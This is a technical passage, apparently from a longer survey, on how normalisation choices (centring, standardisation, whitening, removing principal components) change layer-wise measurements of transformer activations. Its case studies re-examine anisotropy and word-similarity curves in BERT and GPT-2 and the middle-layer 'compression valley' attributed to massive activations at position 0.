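Standardising gives every coordinate a variance of 1, so an outlier dimension counts no more than any other. Correlations between coordinates remain. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, standardised each layer because coordinate variances differed substantially between layers, which can make probes harder to train at some layers than at others.

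Another option is to remove the top k principal components, with u₁ to uₖ as their directions:

h′ₜ = (hₜ − μ) − Σⱼ [(hₜ − μ) · uⱼ] uⱼ

Removing the top principal components deletes the directions of greatest variance and leaves the rest unchanged. This can erase differences between vectors. After centring, the four vectors vary equally along their second and third coordinates. Removing the second coordinate as a "top component" would move both (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0) to the origin, and no later measurement could distinguish them.

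Whitening keeps all the directions but gives them equal variance and removes the correlations between them. With C for the covariance matrix of the layer:

h′ₜ = C^(−1/2) (hₜ − μ)

Whitening divides the component along each direction by √λ, where λ is the variance in that direction, so the weakest directions grow the most. Practical versions usually add a small constant to λ to limit this. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), for instance, standardises first and then applies regularised whitening, using statistics from about 200,000 activations per model. Whitening leaves only structure that means and covariances don't describe, such as clusters. If a sample has no more tokens than dimensions, even that structure usually disappears, because full whitening over the directions present makes all the tokens equally far apart.

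### Which measurements change

A measurement is invariant to a transformation if the transformation doesn't change its value. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that preprocessing adds invariances to a measure. For example, Euclidean distance normally depends on norm, but after per-token normalisation it doesn't. The table describes each measurement without preprocessing, except for CKA's usual centring.

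| Measurement | One scale per layer | One scale per token | Centring | Standardisation | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | same | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Euclidean distance | changes | changes | same | changes | changes |
| Linear CKA | same | changes | same | changes | changes |
| Linear probe, unregularised | same | changes | same | same | same |
| Linear probe, regularised | changes | changes | same | changes | changes |
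| Singular-value entropy | same | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Nearest-neighbour distance ratio | same | changes | same | changes | changes |

Cosine similarity divides by both norms, so neither kind of scaling affects it. Centring moves the origin from which it measures angles, and standardisation and whitening also stretch some directions more than others.

Centring doesn't change Euclidean distances because the mean cancels in hₜ − hᵤ. Scaling a whole layer by one number multiplies every distance by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Scaling each token separately can change that order, and so can standardisation and whitening, because they stretch some directions more than others.

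CKA centres the activations and divides out each layer's scale, so doing either beforehand doesn't change the result. Scaling each token separately changes how much the tokens count relative to one another. Standardisation and whitening change how much each direction counts.

An unregularised linear probe with an intercept can undo any fixed, invertible linear map by adjusting its weights, and any shift by adjusting its intercept. This covers everything in the table except per-token scaling. The entry "same" applies when the probe has one best solution and training reaches it. With more dimensions than examples, many probes can fit the training data perfectly, and scaling may then affect which one training finds.

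Regularisation penalises large probe weights. If activations shrink tenfold, the probe needs weights ten times larger to make the same predictions, so even dividing a whole layer by a single number changes the result when the penalty strength is fixed. Standardisation and whitening change how strongly the penalty applies to each direction, and per-token scaling changes the data in a way that no change to the weights can undo. Centring has no effect if the penalty excludes the intercept.

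Singular-value entropy depends only on each singular value's share of the total, so multiplying all of a layer's activations by one constant doesn't change it. Per-token scaling gives less weight to tokens with large activation vectors, and centring removes the mean, which often accounts for the largest share. Standardisation gives every coordinate the same variance. Whitening makes all the nonzero singular values equal, which raises each layer's entropy to the maximum for its rank, so layers with the same rank have the same entropy.

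Some estimates of intrinsic dimension use the nearest-neighbour ratio, which is a token's distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by its distance to the nearest. Scaling a whole layer by one factor multiplies both distances equally, and centring changes neither, so the ratio stays the same. The other three normalisations can change the ratio and even which tokens are the nearest neighbours.

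The table has no column for the remaining corrections because they can change every row. The model's own normalisation combines per-token scaling with uneven gains. Removing principal components deletes information that even an unregularised probe might need. Leaving out position 0 doesn't change the cosine or distance between any two other tokens, but does change averages, fitted probes and everything else that depends on the whole sample.

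### When a correction destroys signal

Every correction ignores some differences between sets of activations, so it destroys signal when the property under study is one of those differences. Per-token normalisation, for instance, treats h and 3h as equal. This removes almost nothing that the next sublayer can read, but it does remove the size needed to determine how far that sublayer's output will turn the residual stream.

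Norm may also carry information about the text. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Tell-Tale Norm* that it indicates how intensively a model is reasoning. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, they found consistently larger norms when the model reasoned step by step than when it answered directly. Using one scale per layer would preserve this difference, but per-token normalisation would erase it. However, the two kinds of answer contain different words, which could account for part of the difference.

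The comparison across layers is weaker. In four models, the norm had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with the strength of features linked to reasoning. Both quantities rise with depth, so they would correlate even if reasoning had no effect on the norm.

Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the activations with the largest norms by 0.1 in the last quarter of the layers, which hurt performance much more than doing the same to randomly chosen activations. The result shows that the tokens with these activations matter, but it doesn't isolate the role of norm, because shrinking an activation also makes everything that earlier layers wrote smaller relative to what later layers write. Norm seems dispensable for other properties. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering*, probes for several concepts worked almost as well on unit-length activations as on raw ones.

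Large coordinates can matter. When Macocco and colleagues set the outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B to zero, its predictions got worse. But variance is not a reliable guide to importance. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used the weights of attention heads to find two directions in the residual stream that are distinct from the top principal components and the outlier dimensions. Deleting them removed 82–96% of the ability to continue a repeated sequence in six models. A measurement dominated by the largest directions could miss these two, which is a reason to correct for size, but removing the largest directions could also discard something the model needs.

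Whitening has the opposite problem, since it amplifies directions that may hold little except noise. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) acknowledges that multiplying by the inverse of small singular values is numerically unstable. Sampling error makes this worse. Suppose a layer has d = 4,096 directions, each with a true variance of 1. For n independent samples, random-matrix theory puts the estimated variances roughly between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))². With 10,000 activations, that range is 0.13 to 2.69, so whitening would stretch some directions 2.8 times by chance alone. With 200,000 activations, the range narrows to 0.73 to 1.31. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so real samples need to be larger.

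Whether whitening helps depends on the task. In *WhiteningBERT* (2021), it raised the average score on seven sentence-similarity tasks for every model tested, from 39.4 to 67.6 for T5-large. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) found that it lowered classification accuracy for all eight models on all seven datasets, by up to 11 points. Invertible whitening would not change the accuracy of an ideal unregularised linear classifier, so these losses do not imply that whitening deleted the information needed for classification. They probably come from regularisation, incomplete training or poorly estimated statistics.

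In the layer-matching experiment, Kornblith and colleagues found the matching layer only 10.6% of the time with one version of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), against 99.3% with CKA. When both layers have the same width, this version of CCA is equivalent to CKA on whitened activations. The researchers argue that the relative sizes of directions are consistent between networks and useful, so an index should not ignore them. In transformers, however, CCA did slightly better than most of the other indexes, including linear CKA.

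Finally, a statistic fitted separately at each layer can create differences between layers. For example, suppose layers A and B have two coordinates each. The first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 in both layers. The second has a standard deviation of 0.01 in A, all of it noise, and is constant in B. With the mean removed but no standardisation, the singular-value entropy is 0.001 in A and 0 in B. Standardisation multiplies the noise in A by 100 and leaves the constant in B at zero, so the entropies become 0.69 and 0, and a plot would show a sharp drop between two layers that were almost identical.

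Removing a fixed number of principal components carries a similar risk. Two components held nearly all the variance in Qwen3-8B, while in OPT-6.7B it took thousands. If two layers of one model differed that much, removing two components from each would delete nearly all the variance from one and possibly very little from the other. Using the same means, standard deviations and directions at every layer would avoid such artefacts but bring back the growth in norm.

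## Case: word similarity in BERT and GPT-2

Cosine similarity ignores the norm of activations, so growth in the norm cannot distort it, but it does depend on a layer's mean and outlier dimensions. Both affected two influential early results, which seemed to show that the late layers of transformers lose information about what individual words mean.

### The original curves

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Kawin Ethayarajh asked how much a model's vector for a word depends on the surrounding sentence. A model that ignored context would give "dog" the same vector everywhere. Ethayarajh ran sentences with recurring words through BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo (an older, recurrent network) and calculated each word's self-similarity at each layer l:

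SelfSimₗ(w) = average of cos(x, y) over all pairs of occurrences of w

This number is hard to interpret alone, because random words were also similar. In GPT-2, the average cosine of two random words was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and then rose steeply, to almost 1 in layer 12. A self-similarity of 0.95 would mean little variation between contexts if random words had a cosine of 0, but a great deal if they had a cosine of 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted a separate baseline at each layer:

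Baselineₗ = average of cos(x, y) over random pairs of word occurrences

SelfSim*ₗ(w) = SelfSimₗ(w) − Baselineₗ

The adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in all three models and was close to zero in the last layer of GPT-2. The paper concluded that upper layers produce more context-specific vectors. It also compared each word's vector with the average vector of its sentence, again after subtracting the baseline. This similarity rose with depth in ELMo, mostly fell in BERT and stayed near zero in most layers of GPT-2, where vectors for words from the same sentence were hardly more similar than vectors for words picked at random.

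The second result, on word meaning, comes from *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings* (Bommasani, Davis and Cardie, 2020). They averaged each word's vectors over many sentences into a single vector, ranked nearly 5,000 word pairs by cosine similarity, and compared the rankings with human ratings. With 100,000 sentences in total, agreement for the 12-layer BERT was highest in layers 0 to 3 and dropped sharply after that.

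However, the best layer depended on how many sentences went into the averages. For the 24-layer BERT on SimLex-999, one of the four sets of ratings, the best layer was layer 1 with 100,000 sentences, layer 6 with 500,000 and layer 15 with a million. Bommasani and colleagues inferred that vectors in later layers vary more between contexts and so need averaging over more sentences.

### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

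Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, pointed out that a cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖)

The terms, averaged over random pairs, add up to the layer's anisotropy, so we can see how much each coordinate contributes. If all 768 coordinates of a model contributed equally, each would contribute 0.13% of the total.

They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and XLNet (a 2019 model that learns to predict words in varying orders), and sampled 500,000 token pairs. All four models have 12 layers and 768 coordinates. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one coordinate supplied 99.0% and 99.6% of the average cosine similarity between tokens. In the last layer, the dominant coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77. The largest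 share from any one coordinate was 3.1% in Word2Vec and 10.5% in GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

A coordinate that is large but constant could raise all the cosines without affecting which pairs are most similar. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the coordinate with the largest contribution, recalculated the cosines and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained (r²). A value near 1 means that deleting the coordinate barely changed the pairs' relative similarities.

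| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from largest coordinate | Share from three largest | r² without the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 97.8% | 0.028 |

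In layer 11 of BERT, the other 767 coordinates together explain less than 5% of the variance in cosine similarity. That share (r²) was 0.999 for the input embeddings and 0.459 at layer 4. A layer-wise curve of cosine similarity in BERT therefore measures the whole vector at the input but mostly one coordinate by layer 11.

In GPT-2, the problem comes from several coordinates. Deleting one from the last layer leaves an r² of 0.819, but deleting three leaves 0.232. The second figure may belong to deleting five, because the paper prints identical values for three and five coordinates in every transformer, which looks like a copying error.

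Switching to Euclidean distance does not solve the problem. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted GPT-2's highest-variance coordinates (three or five; it is again unclear which), r² for distances was 0.002 at layer 9 and 0.974 at layer 11. Position 0 is a likely cause of this jump, since its extreme values shrink near the last layer.

### Why subtracting the average is not enough

The baseline in the 2019 paper was a reasonable attempt to correct for anisotropy, but subtraction fails even when the dominant coordinate is constant. Suppose every vector consists of one coordinate with the value c and a remaining part of length s. For two tokens with remaining parts x and y:

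cos(u, v) = (c² + x · y) / (c² + s²)

For random pairs, x · y averages about zero, so the baseline is B = c² / (c² + s²). Subtracting it gives:

cos(u, v) − B = x · y / (c² + s²) = (1 − B) · cos(x, y)

The result is the similarity of interest, cos(x, y), multiplied by 1 − B, which shrinks as anisotropy rises. Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average cosine of 0.461 at layer 8 of GPT-2 and 0.885 at layer 12. If occurrences of the same word had a cosine of 0.6 in the remaining coordinates at both layers, the adjusted self-similarity would still fall from 0.32 to 0.07. The vectors would seem to have become much more context-specific, even though only the size of a constant had changed.

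More generally, a cosine cannot exceed 1, so the adjusted self-similarity cannot exceed 1 − B. In a layer where random words have a cosine of almost 1, the adjusted self-similarity must be close to zero. The baseline therefore guaranteed the near-zero value in the last layer of GPT-2, so that value is not evidence about context. Dividing by 1 − B would correct the measure in this idealised case.

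Subtracting a baseline doesn't help if the dominant coordinate varies between tokens. Suppose two occurrences of "dog" have the activations (10, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0), and an occurrence of "cat" has (10, 0, 1). The first coordinate depends on the position in the text and the other two on the word. The two occurrences of "dog" have a cosine of 0.93, while the first "dog" and "cat" have a cosine of 0.99. Subtracting a baseline lowers both cosines equally, so the first "dog" still appears more similar to "cat" than to the second "dog". Without the first coordinate, the cosine would be 1 between the two occurrences of "dog" and 0 between "dog" and "cat".

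For the same reason, subtracting any constant from the cosines doesn't change correlations. The r² of 0.046 in layer 11 of BERT would stay the same, and so would the agreement with human ratings, which depends only on how a layer ranks the word pairs.

### The curves after correction

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the 2019 analysis after deleting the five coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine in each layer. They also repeated the comparison with human ratings after standardising each layer. All four curves changed.

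| Curve over depth | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine of random tokens | GPT-2: 0.46 at layer 8, 0.89 at layer 12. XLNet: 0.02 at layer 1, 0.98 at layer 11 | At most 0.25 in every layer of every model |
| Self-similarity of a word | No higher than for random tokens in late layers of GPT-2 and XLNet | High at all layers, and above the random level |
| Similarity of words in a sentence | Different shape in each model | Rises steadily with depth |
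| Agreement with human ratings | Drops in late layers | Late layers match or beat middle ones |

The result in the first row is partly guaranteed by the method. Deleting the coordinates that contribute most to an average has to lower it, and the researchers chose which five to delete separately for each layer. The result is still informative because it took only five of the 768 coordinates, and because models with very different curves looked alike after the deletion.

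The human ratings are better evidence, since the correction does not use them. For this test, Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences, as Bommasani and colleagues had done, and tried four corrections. Standardisation was the most successful and improved agreement with the ratings everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. Replacing each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector improved agreement in all layers of all models, though often by less than standardisation did.

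The other two corrections failed in some of the layers that needed them most. Subtracting the mean vector helped in most cases but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates have large variances as well as large means. Centring shifts a coordinate's values without reducing their spread, as in the dog and cat example. Removing the mean and the top seven principal components left agreement poor in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Removing only one component worked better in RoBERTa, but no number of components helped much in GPT-2.

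The claims that late layers represent word meanings badly, and that occurrences of one word in GPT-2's last layer are no more alike than random words, therefore do not hold. It is still plausible that vectors depend more on context in later layers. The larger samples that late layers needed in the 2020 experiment give this weaker claim some support, although outlier values that vary with position could also explain that need, since they too would average out over more sentences. The corrected agreement with human ratings cannot show whether the weaker claim is true, because averaging over hundreds of contexts hides the variation between them.

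### Whether the model uses these coordinates

A similarity measure that mostly reflects the dominant coordinates might be the right one if those coordinates also dominated the model's computation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether they did by setting one coordinate at a time to zero and measuring how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. They used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and averaged it over 10,000 predictions for the last four layers of each model.

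In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate the cosine barely changed the predictions. This mismatch between influence on the cosine and influence on predictions was milder in BERT. Zeroing a dominant coordinate often had more effect on predictions than zeroing an ordinary one, but the effect was far smaller than the coordinate's share of the cosine.

Their values also varied with superficial properties of the text. In many layers, the highest-variance coordinate had one range of values for full stops or for tokens at position 0 and another for all other tokens. Pairs of tokens at position 0 had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, compared with 0.62 for tokens at other positions. Much of the apparent variation in similarity may therefore come from differences between punctuation, first tokens and all other tokens.

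Outlier dimensions may do more than this, since Pythia-12B's predictions got clearly worse when Macocco and colleagues zeroed 36 of them together. The results may disagree partly because the methods differ. Removing coordinates one at a time can miss a function that several of them share, and Macocco and colleagues chose coordinates by typical magnitude instead of by contribution to the cosine.

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) cites work by Puccetti and colleagues from 2022 that links outlier dimensions to both word frequency and strong attention patterns. Rudman and colleagues (2023) concluded that these dimensions encode task-specific knowledge. Standardisation plays down the effect of frequency, which is right for a study of word meaning but would hide part of the subject in a study of how a model predicts the next token.

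### The origin of anisotropy

An older explanation attributes anisotropy to the many rare tokens in the vocabulary. During training, each prediction lowers the scores of all the tokens that did not occur. Rare tokens seldom have their scores raised, so their embeddings drift in a common direction.

Godey and colleagues tested this by measuring the average cosine in models without such a vocabulary. Their results show that rare words cannot be the whole explanation. Models that read and predict single characters or bytes were also anisotropic, and some seemed even more so than ordinary ones. In speech transformers, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer of every model. All but two of the image transformers had some clearly anisotropic layers, whereas most convolutional image networks (an older design without attention) showed little anisotropy.

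They proposed that attention itself encourages anisotropy. An attention head computes a query and a key for each token, scores each pair by the dot product of one token's query with another's key, and converts the scores into weights with a softmax. When the researchers added the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer block, a longer vector made attention sharper, concentrating the weights on fewer tokens. In checkpoints from the training of BERT models, the average query and average key of most heads gradually came to point in the same or opposite directions, while attention became sharper.

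The link between these last two observations is less direct than it seems. For a query q and a key k, with k̄ as the average key:

q · k = q · k̄ + q · (k − k̄)

The first term is the same for every key, and adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax output. A large product between the average query and the average key therefore cannot sharpen attention by itself. A long average query can, because it enlarges the second term for every token, so the same keys get more attention each time. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they found correlated factors and did not prove what causes anisotropy.

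If anisotropy helps attention to focus, it is not simply a defect. Attempts to remove it have had mixed results. Godey and colleagues cite studies in which more isotropic vectors were better for distinguishing word senses, and two studies from 2023 suggesting that anisotropy may do no harm. Whitening, as described earlier, raised scores on sentence similarity but lowered them on classification. These results are about how useful the vectors are for a given task. Comparing layers requires a measure that responds to the same thing at every depth, and raw cosine similarity does not do this, even if anisotropy is harmless to the model.

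The activations in a layer can have a high average cosine and still be well spread within smaller clusters. Timkey and van Schijndel cite a 2021 paper by Cai and colleagues, who found separate clusters of activations that were each isotropic. Comparisons within one cluster could then be informative even where comparisons across the whole layer are not.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Outliers in newer models vary widely in size. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) examined 25 models and found that the largest activations reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. They also counted the principal components needed to capture a given share of the variance. The counts for each model's middle layer follow.

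| Model | Coordinates | Components for 50% | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 768 | 100 | 451 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 | 794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 | 2,051 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 | 2,279 |

In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Qwen2.5, the Euclidean distance between tokens would mostly reflect one direction. In their last layers, 90% of the variance was spread over 914, 1,925 and 452 directions, respectively. Raw distances in these models would therefore change abruptly near the last layer, for reasons that may have little to do with words. The variance in Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 is spread much more evenly.

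Cosine similarity can mislead even when variance is spread evenly. BERT's middle layer needs 100 principal components to explain half the variance, yet Timkey and van Schijndel found that one coordinate supplied 79% of the average cosine at layer 6, and that r² without it was only 0.34. This is possible because principal components describe variation around the mean, while a cosine also depends on the mean. Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 would need the same coordinate-by-coordinate test before anyone could trust their raw cosines.

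The choice of tokens may explain part of the difference between model families. The figure of 30 to 40 for Llama-3-8B is surprising, given the extreme norm at position 0 in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. But Li and Subramani recorded activations only at selected words, and Llama's tokenizer normally puts a beginning-of-sequence token first, so no word occupies position 0. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 normally have no such token, so the first word is at position 0. The English sentences averaged only 6.5 words, so first words could be a sizeable part of the sample. Repeating the count without them would test this explanation.

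More recent data suggest that anisotropy in large models arises mostly in the layers, not in the input embeddings. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) measured the average cosine between rows of the embedding table, which holds each token's vector before the first layer. It was 0.01 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.02 for Qwen3-32B, 0.05 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.13 for Llama-3.2-1B. Only the smallest of the six models, SmolLM2-135M, had a high value, 0.45. By contrast, Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 at the layer they examined in Qwen3-8B.

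Shravan also describes GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, excluding SmolLM2. This comparison uses the length of the mean embedding, 22.0 for GPT-OSS and 0.35 for Llama-3.2, which grows with the length of the embeddings themselves. GPT-OSS has an average cosine of 0.05, so the mean of its normalized embeddings has a length of about 0.22. If all its embeddings were equally long, each would have a norm of about 98. The same calculation gives about 1 for Llama-3.2. The 60-fold gap is therefore mostly a difference in scale, and by average cosine GPT-OSS is less anisotropic than Llama-3.2.

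Newer evidence supports the weaker version of the 2019 claim that words lose their identity with depth. Li and Subramani trained linear classifiers to recover a word's base form, such as "walk" from "walked". For English, accuracy was 80–100% in early layers and declined with depth in every group of models. The decline was largest in encoders such as BERT and smallest in the large decoder-only models. Rare words caused most of the errors. Shravan trained a small GPT-2 and found each word's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity after centring. The share of neighbours from the same word family, such as "runner" for "run", fell from 28% in the embeddings to 16% after the second layer. Both results fit a gradual shift from the word itself towards its context, rather than the collapse to the level of random words that the uncorrected GPT-2 curves had suggested.

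## Case: the fall in entropy in the middle layers

A few coordinates distorted the cosine curves of BERT and GPT-2. In newer models, a single token can similarly distort the curve of entropy across layers. Many researchers have interpreted the fall in this curve in the middle layers as compression of information.

### The compression valley

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) ran Wikipedia passages of at least 30 tokens through several models and measured how evenly each passage's token vectors spread over directions. In the decoder-only model Pythia-410M, this evenness fell sharply in the middle layers and recovered in later layers. They called this dip a compression valley.

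The measure is matrix-based entropy. For a prompt of T tokens, the token vectors form the rows of a matrix X with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σ σₖ²

This is the singular-value entropy from the section on normalisation, applied to the tokens of one prompt without subtracting their mean. The squared singular values add up to the total squared length of the token vectors, so pⱼ is the share of that total along the j-th singular direction. H is 0 if all the vectors lie on one line through the origin, and ln T if they are equally long and orthogonal. The exponential e^H is roughly the number of directions the vectors spread across.

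Skean and colleagues read the valley as an information bottleneck, a stage at which the model discards details and keeps what it needs for prediction. The valley was deeper in larger Pythia models, and it deepened during training. BERT's entropy stayed high at all layers, and Mamba, a recurrent-style model, had a flatter curve than Pythia. Among five image transformers, only AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image, had the same valley. The researchers concluded that the valley was caused by autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece of its input from the pieces before it. An earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), had linked compression to better performance. In Llama3-8B, entropy in the intermediate layers had a correlation of −0.43 with performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

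The placement of normalisation could explain the difference between BERT and Pythia equally well as the training objective. BERT is a Post-LN model, so no token's vector can become hundreds of times longer than the others. Pythia has no such limit. Skean and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had retrained with attention in both directions. Entropy was higher than in the original Llama 3 in one version and lower in the other, so these results don't show that the direction of attention explains the difference either.

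### One long vector is enough

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the fall in entropy in the middle layers to massive activations at position 0. It proves that one very long vector forces the entropy down, whatever the other tokens encode.

Let x₀ be the vector at position 0 and M its squared length. Let R be the summed squared length of all the other vectors, and α the fraction of R that lies along the direction of x₀. Then

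σ₁² ≥ M + αR

σ₁² is the largest amount of squared length that any one direction can capture from all the vectors together. The direction of x₀ captures all of M and a fraction α of R, so σ₁² is at least M + αR.

Dividing by the total, M + R, gives a lower limit on the share of the top direction:

p₁ ≥ p, where p = (M + αR) / (M + R)

Entropy is highest if the remaining share, 1 − p, spreads evenly over the other r − 1 directions, where r is the rank of X. This gives an upper limit, valid as long as p is at least 1/r:

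H ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1)

Suppose a prompt has 100 ordinary tokens with norm 1 and a first token with norm 100 that is orthogonal to them. Then M = 10,000, R = 100 and α = 0, so p = 10,000 / 10,100 ≈ 0.99. With r = 101, the three terms are about 0.010, 0.046 and 0.046, and the entropy is at most about 0.10 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). If all 101 vectors were equally long and orthogonal, the entropy would be 4.6 nats.

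For an orthogonal first token, the entropy also splits exactly into two parts:

H = [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] + (1 − p) · H(other tokens)

The bracket depends only on the lengths. The arrangement of the other 100 tokens affects only the last term, which contributes about 1% of its normal value.

| Position 0 | Other tokens (norm 1) | Share of top direction | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
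| Left out | 100, orthogonal | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Norm 1 | 100, orthogonal | 0.01 | 4.62 |
| Norm 10 | 100, orthogonal | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Norm 100 | 100, orthogonal | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Norm 100 | 100, identical | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Norm 100 | 1,000, orthogonal | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Left out | 100, identical | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With a long vector at position 0, the entropy is 0.10 if the ordinary tokens are as diverse as possible and 0.06 if they have collapsed into a single vector. Without position 0, the same two cases give 4.61 and 0. A very low entropy in the middle layers is therefore compatible with any arrangement of the ordinary tokens. Having ten times as many ordinary tokens also raises the entropy from 0.10 to 0.93, because position 0 then makes up less of the total.

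Squaring the singular values increases the first token's effect on the entropy. Skean and colleagues also use the effective rank, which is calculated like e^H but from the unsquared values. With a first token of norm 100 and 100 orthogonal tokens of norm 1, the effective rank is 20, while e^H is only 1.1. The effective rank is therefore not always a lower bound on e^H, although they present it as one. Two papers on compression may thus report very different amounts of it for the same vectors.

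### The match with real models

The theorem doesn't establish whether real models have a long enough vector at position 0. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues checked this in six models, from Pythia-410M to LLaMA3 8B, on 7,500 school maths problems. In each model, the entropy fell at the layers where the norm at position 0 rose sharply, typically by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers. The layer-to-layer changes in entropy and the norm had an average correlation of −0.9. LLaMA3 8B fitted this pattern least well because its vector at position 0 is very long at almost every layer, so there is little change to correlate. Code, web text and harder maths problems gave very similar curves.

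In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the upper limit on entropy was very close to the measured value. This is good evidence that position 0 accounts for how far the entropy falls. It does not show how diverse the other tokens are, because entropies of 0.06 and 0.10 nats look the same on a plot that runs up to several nats.

Vector length can also explain why the entropy recovers in the last layers. The norm at position 0 levels off or falls there while the other tokens' norms rise steeply, so the ratio between them drops from more than 1,000 to less than 10. In the table above, the entropy is back to 3.00 at a ratio of 10. The recovery may therefore reflect the ordinary growth of norms with depth. Gemma 7B supports the view that the ratio is what matters. Its token vectors all start out long, and the imbalance arises because the ordinary tokens' vectors shrink in the early layers, then grow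 again in the late ones.

The strongest evidence comes from an ablation. In LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the first layer's MLP adds at position 0 and left everything else in place. The norm at position 0 then stayed within twice that of the other tokens, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5, whereas it fell to 0.02 in the intact model. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the norm grows in more than one step. Deleting one of these steps made the fall in entropy smaller, and deleting all of them eliminated it.

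The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's text gives these values in bits, but its figures label them as normalised entropy. For 100 tokens, half the maximum entropy would be 2.3 nats, or about ten directions. Half a bit would be only 0.35 nats, or about 1.4 directions, which is severe compression. A further experiment clipped the largest value at position 0 in Pythia-410M, but the text and the figure caption contradict each other on whether this raised or lowered the entropy.

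### The missing curve

Deleting an MLP output changes the inputs to every later layer, so the spread of ordinary tokens in the ablated LLaMA3 8B is a poor guide to their spread in the intact model. The ablated model may not even be a competent language model, since setting the massive activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B completely ruined its predictions.

A much simpler check is to drop the first row of X and recalculate the entropy, without changing the model. Neither *Layer by Layer* nor the paper by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues reports this curve, or one in which every token has unit length, and no later replication appears to report either. It is therefore unknown whether the valley remains after the most obvious correction, though the calculation would take minutes.

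Some indirect evidence suggests that much of the fall in entropy would disappear. Skean and colleagues measured compression at several points inside each layer and found a marked drop only after the residual additions, while the states before them, including the one just before attention, often showed mild compression. They took this to mean that residual connections filter out noise. A long vector at position 0 would produce the same pattern, because the vector keeps its full length in the residual stream, while the normalisation before attention shrinks it to about the length of the others. The comparison is imperfect because the raw outputs of attention and the MLP are different vectors from those in the stream, and their spread could differ for other reasons.

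Li and Subramani's counts of principal components are also hard to reconcile with a collapse of the word vectors. In their sample from Llama-3.1-8B, which probably left out position 0, the variance in the middle layer was spread over hundreds of directions. But they pooled words from many sentences and subtracted the mean, so the tokens of any one prompt could still be more alike than these counts suggest.

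In other models, the valley might remain without position 0 because the tokens' vectors share a large mean. For unit-length vectors, the share of the top direction is at least as large as their average cosine. Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 at one layer of Qwen3-8B. A prompt of 100 such tokens would have an entropy of at most about 0.10 nats, the same as in the worked example, even with no long vector. Only centring would then show how much the tokens differ from one another.

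Dropping one row may not be enough, because LLaMA2-7B also has massive activations at the first full stop or line break. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that n such tokens would confine most of the squared length to at most n directions, so the entropy would still be low. A sound test would exclude all of these tokens before computing the mean and report the curve both with and without centring.

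### Artefact or mechanism

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the fall in entropy and the attention sink as two signs of the same real mechanism. One could instead conclude that the fall is an artefact of pooling one unusual token with the rest.

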